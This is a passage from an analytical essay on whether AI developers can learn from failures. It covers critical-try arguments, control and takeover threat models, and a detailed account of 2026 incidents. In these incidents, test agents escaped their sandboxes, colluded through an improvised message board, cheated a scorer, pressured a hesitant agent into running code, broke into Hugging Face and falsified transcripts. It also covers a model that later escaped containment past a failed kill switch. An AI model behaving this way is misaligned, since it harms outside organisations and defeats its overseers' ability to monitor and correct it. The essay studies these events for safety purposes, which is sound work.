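Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all AI systems are trustworthy and the other half would turn on people if they expected to succeed. The untrustworthy ones behave well in most tests because they know they would lose, but they slip up in 2 per cent of them. After 100 independent tests without a slip, the probability that a system is trustworthy rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and after 300 it reaches 99.8 per cent. But if more capable untrustworthy systems slip up in only 0.01 per cent of tests, 300 clean results raise the probability to just 51 per cent. Testers would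 see the same clean record in both cases, so they could not tell how much it should reassure them without knowing how often untrustworthy systems slip up.

### How much people could learn in advance

In 2022, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (making them do what people intend), wrote the best-known reply to an earlier list of Yudkowsky's arguments. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he complained that Yudkowsky often moved from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected such experiments to give a lot of useful feedback, as they do in ordinary research and development.

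Yudkowsky now says he never meant the second claim, which narrows the disagreement. Several commenters on his essay conclude that the remaining dispute is about how much carries over, and that historical analogies cannot settle it. They seem right. The Maginot Line shows that lessons from one war can fail in the next, but many other lessons have carried over, and the example gives no reason to expect AI to resemble the failures more than the successes, or the reverse.

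In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks describes a series of critical tries. Each level of capability carries some chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe, and people can substantially change that chance by preparing with weaker systems. They can study how those systems go wrong, strengthen the world's defences and use the systems to do safety research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it and how closely the weaker systems resemble the stronger ones. The series ends either in catastrophe or when people hand over to AI systems that can manage the remaining risks.

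Marks had earlier suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct the problem. In the invented example, researchers would study systems that slip up in 2 per cent of tests before they faced any that slip up in 0.01 per cent. Finding out why the systems deceive and removing the cause would help a lot. If researchers only penalised the deception they could see, they might produce systems that still deceive but slip up less often.

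Another commenter expects that most of the hope lies in handing safety research over to AI, which makes it harder to say which try is the critical one. It could be the handover itself, the first time AI systems could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence those systems later build.

Commenters also point out that having only one try does not make failure likely. Germany had only one try in 1940 too, and its plan worked. The chance of success depends on how closely the critical try resembles the tries before it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example of a difficult task that people got right the first time, after practising with less at stake. Two months before Apollo 11 landed, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. This is decent evidence that rehearsal can work, but an advanced AI system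 might be able to tell a rehearsal from the real event, a problem the Apollo programme did not face.

### Whether there has to be a critical try

Carlsmith also asked, in 2024, whether people could avoid ever facing a critical try. He ties critical tries to a *decisive strategic advantage*, which AI systems have if they would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if they tried. From then on, limits on the systems' abilities no longer keep people safe, so safety depends on what the systems choose to do. He distinguishes four ways AI systems could come to have this advantage.

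| Who could overpower humanity | What would have to go wrong | Prospects for avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system by itself | That system tries | Fairly good, if people keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Several systems working together | They all try, and they coordinate | Worse, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Many systems acting separately within a short time | They all seek power at about the same time | Worse still, because preventing them from communicating would not be enough |
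| Many systems acting separately over a long time | They seek power one after another | Better than for a short time, because people can deal with one before the next |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system could ever take over. But defending a network against a superhuman AI hacker may require a superhuman AI defender, and supervising one system may require another system. This protection reduces the danger from any one system but makes people depend more on all of them together. People can still keep the systems from communicating secretly, use simpler software for some of the guarding, and prefer defences they can check themselves.

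Systems that never communicate might still act at the same moment. A war or natural disaster could give them all the same opportunity, or one system's attempt could prompt the others to join in. This is more likely if the systems have similar faults, and copies of one model have identical ones. Having a hundred copies guard one another would therefore add little protection, just as Ireland's separate potato plots did little to limit the blight because they mostly grew the same variety. Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps not much if the developers use similar data and training methods.

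Carlsmith's distinctions let people work on delaying each kind of advantage without first agreeing on how likely AI systems are to seek power.

### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not expect a single decisive moment. "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously over decades. They distinguish between new AI methods (such as large language models), the products that use them, and the slower changes in how people and organisations work.

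Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to diffuse slowly, partly because people are cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. The healthcare software company Epic produced a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the doctors' own diagnoses.

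Organisations also take time to change. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Learning by doing is also slow when errors can kill. The program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could not safely make each round of road tests much larger than the one before.

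If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most harms from AI will be timely, appearing while the technology is still spreading. They recommend resilience and oppose *nonproliferation*, policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They argue that such limits would be very hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could affect thousands of products. They also think regulators can stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, citing fire safety in the American garment industry as one precedent.

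Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Yudkowsky that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly, the owner would stop using it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to fears about systems that misunderstand instructions, but a system that hides its aims could pass all the early tests. They call deception an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Both methods would help with the untrustworthy systems in the earlier example, because neither relies on waiting for a system to misbehave. It is uncertain how well they would work on a system much more capable than its examiners.

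Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their proposals carry a risk. Promoting openly released models, for instance, would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue such proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. That is sensible for most policies, but less so for releasing model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

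### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly all of this. The organisation is best known for "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The paper argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without institutional approval. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

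The two sides are partly measuring different things. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Most people in a profession can take up a technology quickly and still use it for little of their work. Figures from 2024 and 2025 are also a poor guide to how much people use AI now.

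In its stronger argument, the AI Futures Project expects the greatest dangers to come from AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies do not need approval from a hospital or regulator to use a new model in their own research, so slow diffusion elsewhere would not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection, arguing that AI causes harm mainly when people deploy it, so the speed of research matters less. But using a model to design its successor is itself one of the most consequential ways to deploy it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reasons for optimism do not cover armed forces.

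The critics accept that controls such as monitoring and restricted access help early on, when AI is close to human ability, because they gain time. But they doubt that these controls would hold against much more capable systems. Good passwords can protect an office against ordinary criminals, but it would need very different precautions against a determined foreign intelligence service. The critics also say that change can be continuous and still be too fast to adapt to, a point Yudkowsky makes about the German invasion.

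Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (AI causing disaster by pursuing goals that nobody intended) a *speculative* risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could settle the matter. The AI Futures Project replies that people still have to act before it is settled. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways people were thinking about COVID-19. Some extrapolated from its exponential growth, while others noted that most alarming predictions do not come true. The second group's rule was sensible, but people who followed it lost time to prepare. The example is selective, and one could answer it with predicted disasters that never came. Still, it shows that a
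speculative risk is not necessarily safe to ignore when the evidence may arrive too late.

### Adapting society to AI

Whichever side is right about speed, people can prepare for AI systems that they fail to make safe. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe two approaches. One is to change what AI systems can do or who gets them, and the other is to change the society around them. They think the first will become less practical as AI gets cheaper. The computing to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Governments cannot easily supervise thousands of small developers, and some of them will leave out safeguards.

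Bernardi and colleagues trace harm through a chain of events. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Society can intervene at each of the last three steps:

1. *Avoid.* Make the dangerous use harder or less attractive.
2. *Defend.* If the use happens anyway, reduce the chance that it succeeds or the harm it does.
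3. *Remedy.* If the harm occurs, limit its wider effects.

One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a country's power grid. Governments can make such attacks less likely by detecting intruders early and agreeing to prosecute them across borders. Grid operators can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers find them. If the grid goes down anyway, engineers who have practised restarting it can restore it sooner, and hospitals can keep working on backup generators, which would be just as useful after a storm.

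To keep up with new dangers, society has to repeatedly assess the risks, choose suitable responses, and carry them out while measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to go through this cycle "resilience". Their meaning is wider than Wildavsky's, because the cycle can begin with a forecast as well as with a harm. For example, two American government research agencies funded infrastructure protection before AI tools for finding software flaws had become widespread.

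Other work tries to make resilience measurable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates measures that keep essential services running during a shock from those that make society less vulnerable to the next one. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes that these aims can conflict, since coping means preserving an existing system and adapting may mean replacing it. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) adapts that framework to assess what each AI company contributes to society's ability to withstand risks from AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such scores could help governments notice gaps, but the pandemic index that ranked the United States and Britain highest in 2019 is a reason not to trust them too much.

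Bernardi and colleagues admit that fast progress could create problems sooner than society can respond, and that some damage may become permanent if it goes unchecked even for a while. Their framework is also weakest against the most serious dangers. In their example of AI systems that take over important decisions, one remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful systems from power, which works only while the agencies are still able to do so. This remedy could therefore fail in the same way as Viking's radio link.

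### Releasing systems in steps

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release powerful systems in stages to allow time for adaptation. OpenAI calls its version of this policy *iterative deployment*, releasing AI systems in steps so that developers and society can learn from each. The company has given three main reasons. First, no laboratory can foresee all the ways people will use or abuse a system, so some lessons come only from real use. Second, a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand AI and make rules for it. Third, it is better for society to make its early mistakes while the stakes are fairly low.

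OpenAI was less open in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse. In a 2025 statement on safety, it said its view of progress had since changed. It reasoned that if very powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could prepare only by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects continuous improvement, and so thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

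The policy worked well for Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Soon after its launch in 2023, the chatbot began to make bizarre and hostile remarks in long conversations. The developers had apparently not expected people to have conversations that long. Users reported the behaviour within days, hardly anyone came to harm, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. All five conditions held, although the company learned little from the quick fix about why the chatbot behaved as it did.

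OpenAI's rationale is close to Wildavsky's, and it works only if each step is survivable and developers wait to learn from it before taking the next. A company under pressure from competitors may keep releasing systems but wait less between them. Developers also learn little from public release about dangers that arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research. Public release is better at revealing faults that annoy users than faults that a system has reason to conceal. OpenAI's argument does not answer Yudkowsky's, since a gradual series of systems could still include a first one that is able to win against humans.

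### Whether safety work could make failure worse

If small failures teach useful lessons, preventing them might be a mistake. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument of this kind as a puzzle that defenders of safety work need to answer. They imagine a climber who has no hope of reaching the top of a rock face. Chalk would improve her grip, but it would only let her climb higher before she falls, so a friend at the bottom should refuse to give it to her.

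Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Sooner or later AI will cause a disaster, which the three philosophers take to mean at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The first disaster will probably do more damage if it comes when AI is more capable.
3. Safety work delays that disaster, so AI will be more capable by the time it happens.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make matters worse.

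It seems to follow that people should not do safety work. The third premise is more plausible than it may look. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reach very different conclusions, observe that training models to avoid offensive or harmful answers was instrumental in turning them into commercial products. Safer products attract customers and investment, which fund more capable models.

Cappelen and colleagues expect most replies to fail. They doubt that safety can improve fast enough to rule out disaster, because people and institutions are fallible and causing damage is much easier than preventing it. They add that measures to soften a disaster can backfire by making its timing less predictable. If damage grows with the square of time, a disaster in year 5 does 25 units of damage, while one that is equally likely in year 2 or year 8 does (4 + 64) / 2 = 34 on average. But they allow that their argument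 may not apply to measures that both prevent disasters and soften them. Many of the measures Bernardi and colleagues propose do both.

A more basic reply is that later disasters count as well as the first. Suppose that an early disaster would do 1 unit of damage and a late one 100, and that safety work prevents the early one but leaves a 30 per cent chance of the late one. The expected damage with safety work is then 30. Without it, society suffers the early disaster and still faces some chance of the late one. This is better only if that chance is below 29 per cent, so the early disaster has to reduce the risk of the late one slightly more than the safety work would have.

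An early AI disaster could prompt people to act, since disasters have often moved governments that ignored warnings. But Cappelen and colleagues themselves doubt that people would learn fast enough from one AI failure to prevent the next. If people responded with more safety work, the argument against safety work would apply to that work too. The disaster would help only if they responded in another way, such as by stopping the development of more capable AI, and they could do that without waiting for thousands of deaths.

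The argument is still a useful warning about safety measures that mainly make a system acceptable to customers, but it is much weaker against measures that limit what a system can do or that reveal its faults in a test.

### Losing control without an accident

All the arguments so far assume that something recognisable goes wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of their future without a recognisable failure or any AI system plotting against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does more and more of this work at a lower cost, those who run firms and states will have less reason to consider everyone else's interests.

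Each step in handing decisions to AI may look like an improvement. A company that lets AI make its purchasing decisions saves money, and its competitors have to follow. A government that replaces officials with AI may offer a faster service. The effects also reinforce one another, because people who lose economic power have less political influence to protect what they have left. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the eventual loss of power could be irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

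Trial and error works poorly for a gradual process like this. Society survives every step, but the harm is hard to see and there is no single accident to investigate. People may not learn the lesson until decades after the first mistakes, when they may no longer have the power to correct them. This is Collingridge's dilemma on the scale of a whole society.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality and the concentration of power to be among AI's worst effects, but they think slow, accumulating harms like these are unlikely to be existential. The Industrial Revolution, a comparable upheaval, brought harsh working conditions and great inequality, and people responded over several generations with unions, new political parties and labour laws. That precedent is encouraging, but workers won many of those reforms because they were indispensable to employers and governments. A strike has little effect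 on an employer who no longer needs the strikers, so this lesson might not carry over.

A gradual loss of human control can give measurable signs even without a single failure. Scientists detected the slow loss of ozone because they had measured ozone levels for decades. Statisticians could likewise track the share of national income that goes to workers, the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, and the number of important decisions that no human reviews. None of these figures would prove that people were losing control, and workers' share of income could fall for several reasons. But if the first two figures fell steadily while the third rose, that would be a reason to act while voters still had the power to do so.

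People can also decide in advance which powers they will not hand over to AI. Bernardi and colleagues suggest keeping AI out of certain high-stakes decisions until it has proved trustworthy, which applies trial without error to a few jobs instead of a whole technology. They cite a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 that would have kept the decision to launch nuclear weapons with humans. Such rules have little downside while human judgement is about as good as AI's. The downside will grow if AI becomes much better and rival companies or countries let it make the same decisions, so the rules are easiest to adopt before there is strong pressure to break them.

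## Evidence from AI incidents and the responses to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had told them to. The damage was limited, and within seven weeks both OpenAI and outside investigators had published long accounts of what went wrong. The attack is therefore a good test of whether AI developers can learn from a failure before another one happens.

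### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI gave agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It left out some of the safeguards in its commercial products to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents responsible for the incident ran on an experimental model that the company never intended to release.

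Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, as 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these usually looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

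The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI would score the test. They already had a way to produce the answers but believed an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

A few agents refused to take part, and one reasoned that the others' actions were "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after a different agent told it to and set a six-minute deadline.

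OpenAI's agents entered the live systems of Hugging Face, which cut off their access two days later, on 13 July, according to the blogger Dubach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

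### The warnings before it

The agents had begun to misbehave two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May an agent left the first message asking others for help, and by 26 May some agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the cyber test but advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

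On 5 July, after agents overloaded and crashed an internal service, staff took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weakness they had used. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

OpenAI says that the managers who led the July response did not yet understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. The company had the information, but it had not reached the people who needed it, much as United's warning never reached the TWA crew in 1974. The alerts also had no obvious consequences outside OpenAI, which made it easy to treat them as technical faults, the usual mistake with near misses.

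OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November in a complaint that calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI could hardly have predicted the exact sequence of events, but about six weeks before the attack its staff had seen agents communicate without permission and reach the internet. The company also accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signs.

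The test was itself a precaution of the kind that Morone and Woodhouse recommended, but it was not a safe pilot.

### Incidents that came to light later

The disclosure in July led others to examine their own systems more closely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a "wave of admissions" that followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and it reported a fourth incident in September. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Meta also found that its systems had broken into places they should not have.

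OpenAI also found that in June its agents had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. On 25 September OpenAI said it was reviewing several incidents in which agents searching US government websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in one case agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. None of the US incidents appears to have exposed non-public information.

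| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Disclosed | Longest delay from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July, by OpenAI | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents enter a Medicare portal | June | By September | September, to the Australian government | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April | By July | 30 July | About 4 months |
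| OpenAI agents overstep on US government sites | Summer | By September | 25 September | Up to several months |
| OpenAI research model reaches the internet | 20 September | By late September | Late September | About a week |

Most of the incidents that emerged in September had happened before OpenAI changed its procedures, so they show that discovery was slow, but not necessarily that the reforms failed. The incident of 20 September happened after the changes, so it is better evidence of whether the reforms worked.

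### What the companies changed

OpenAI first shut down the experimental model. By 23 July it had reported that every task using that family of models was closed, but it found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August the company's largest planned training run was still on hold.

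OpenAI's main reforms addressed several causes. The company isolated its test environments more strictly and required another AI system to monitor the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or tests. It began rewarding models for stopping or asking for help when a task is impossible. It also wrote clearer rules about who can stop a test. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false.

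Anthropic described its own response on 31 August in "Improving our alignment and security efforts". It had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

In September OpenAI went further in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", which asks for a reasoned argument that training is safe before it continues. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Like trial without error, the approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, but it can still allow a trial if the developer shows that the possible harm is small or that staff can contain it.

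Safety cases can fail when the people who write them already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found the aircraft's safety case full of errors, partly because those involved had assumed that a type with a thirty-year flying record was safe anyway. An AI developer under commercial pressure may be tempted to make the same assumption about a system that has passed a series of tests.

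### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it was pausing training of its latest models, its second pause in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's "kill switch" also failed.

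OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*, OpenAI chose this because it accepts that models can find flaws even in its most secure test environments, and Anthropic had recently made the same choice. Agents now train in an offline imitation of the internet, with its own search index and copies of web pages. They lose some of the benefit of live browsing, but a mistake they make there should do less harm than one on the real internet.

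In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can stop any model in its research infrastructure within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room breaks down, it blocks every model it covers until staff restore it. This is a better design than Viking's radio link, whose failure left the engineers helpless. It also directly addresses the reported failure of the kill switch.

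OpenAI got better at detecting incidents between July and September, but this did not prevent the September escape. OpenAI says its monitoring system detected that escape, whereas in spring agents kept communicating for two months before anyone understood what was happening.

NPR and Johnson describe no new escape since 1 October in their coverage of California's lawsuit, which is mildly encouraging. But California sued only 46 days after training resumed. In spring, 54 days passed between the agents' first unintended internet access and OpenAI's decision to stop the test, and the Australian government took even longer to learn of the Medicare incident. The lack of reported escapes over these seven weeks could therefore mean either that the new controls worked or that staff had not yet found the next failure.

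### Correction and capability growth

A developer can stop a model in seconds, but finding out why it misbehaved takes much longer. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. By then the developer may be training a more capable model.

METR measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Its "Time Horizon 1.1" estimated in January 2026 that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months. The table uses both figures to show how much task length would grow during some of the delays in 2026, and before the first audits under an Illinois law take effect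 in 2028.

| Delay | Length | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the attack to OpenAI recognising its own agents | 9 days | 5% | 7% |
| From agents' first unintended internet access to the end of the test | 54 days | 37% | 52% |
| From the Medicare access to the report to Australia | About 90 days | 68% | About 100% |
| From the attack to the first Illinois audits | At least 539 days | About 22-fold | About 67-fold |

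By these figures, OpenAI responded quickly to the attack once it knew about it. Responding to the May warnings took long enough for models to become noticeably more capable. A safety law designed for the models of 2026 could apply to very different ones by the time its audits begin, so legislators would do better to set general duties than to specify particular tests.

METR's growth figures come mainly from software tasks, and a model that can complete a task twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent. It also considers measurements above about 16 hours unreliable, because its test has too few tasks that long. The strongest models had reached that limit by May, so nobody has good measurements of the trend since then, and projections to 2028 are even less certain.

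Task length does seem to affect this kind of failure, though. OpenAI found that the longer its agents worked on a problem, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. A model that can work on a hard task for longer has more opportunities to misbehave.

Pausing does little to close the gap by itself. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 20 days in total. Progress continued during them, but even if it had stopped completely, the pauses would have held back growth in task length by only 12 to 17 per cent. Their value depended on what staff fixed in the meantime, as Wildavsky would have expected. AI may also speed up the repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) claims that AI systems can do this work reliably. If so, repairs could get faster as models improve, though someone or something would still have to discover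 the fault first.

### Whether the lessons carried over

In early July, staff repaired the weakness that agents had used, but the agents kept looking and found another within days. Staff needed to learn that agents stuck on impossible tasks will search for any way out, a problem that repairing one piece of software could not address.

OpenAI's later experiments are more encouraging. When the company repeated the cyber test with the instructions and controls from its commercial products, the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But engineers had improved the monitor after studying that incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a new one. The September escape was a fairer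 test, and by OpenAI's account the monitor passed it.

Bad habits carried over between tasks too. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to collaborate through unofficial channels when the tool was off. Training sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and cheating became more common as training went on. The experimental model was therefore already inclined, before the cyber test, to do what caused the trouble. Developers can look for the same habits in training and correct them before a model can do much harm.

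It is harder to tell whether corrections still work when a model thinks nobody is testing it. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason through rules against deceiving people before acting. In tests that differed from the training, one model acted covertly 0.4 per cent of the time, down from 13 per cent. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and further experiments suggested that this explained part of the improvement.

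The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. As Yudkowsky's argument implies, this weakens the evidence from good test results, but not from bad ones in the same way. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test and misbehaved anyway, partly because they were trying to satisfy the scorer. Developers can learn from such failures, but they cannot assume that a model that passes the same test has no other faults.

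### Incident reports and audits

AI has nothing as well developed as aviation's confidential reporting system, but developers now have some legal duties to report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services since January 2026. Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many near misses, including some of the most instructive, would probably fall outside the law.

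The European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

Neither system has yet given the public much to learn from. California's first annual summary is not due until 2027 and will leave out identifying details, and the EU does not routinely publish the reports it receives. The incidents above became public mainly through company statements, victims and outside researchers. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded more openness from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency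 From OpenAI*).

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the public record of AI incidents may be missing many of them. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed. *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), from the local outlet Focal News, reports the state's claim that only 28 of at least 80 incidents had become public.

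The state obtained the higher figure while investigating the company, not from a public register. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and that he accuses OpenAI of failing to comply substantially with it. OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the state and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Both accounts of OpenAI's cooperation could be true, because a company can cooperate on some matters and withhold information on others.

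A lawsuit can force a company to release records, but it may also make staff reluctant to write down near misses. California is seeking penalties against OpenAI and changes to how it works, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The harm to outside organisations may justify this, but a lawsuit is not a good way to collect warnings about small problems.

Outside scrutiny is growing. In November OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (which studies the behaviour of AI systems) and Goodfire (which examines how models work internally). METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can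 withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. An aircraft accident investigator would find such limits hard to accept. Still, these organisations will see much more than outsiders previously could, and they can look for problems before an accident happens.

### Judging the five conditions

All the known incidents were *survivable* for society, and for OpenAI and Hugging Face. The damage from the July attack was limited partly because the agents, which had administrator-level access to some of Hugging Face's systems, were looking for clues about a test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage, so the small loss is little evidence of how well the controls would hold against such agents.

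The attack was easy to notice because hundreds of agents worked at once and wrote openly about what they were doing. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the records its own monitors rely on. The two findings may concern different records, but they give a reason to keep logs that agents cannot access. In a personal essay published by Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last. If future models stop writing down their plans, or write misleading ones, a failure of the same size could be much harder to notice.

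AI agents did harm within days of reaching the internet, whereas the harm from arsenic and CFCs came years later. People responded more slowly. Staff had evidence in May but did not act on its full significance until July, and Anthropic took up to four months to disclose some breaches. Faster monitoring can shorten these delays considerably, but it cannot do the same for lawmaking or for harms that build up gradually.

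The evidence that lessons from one incident transfer to others is mixed. Other developers looked for similar faults after July, and OpenAI's monitor caught a different escape in September. But a repair in July failed within days, and another model found a way onto the internet after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. Developers seem to be learning to catch familiar kinds of misbehaviour better than they are learning to prevent new ones.

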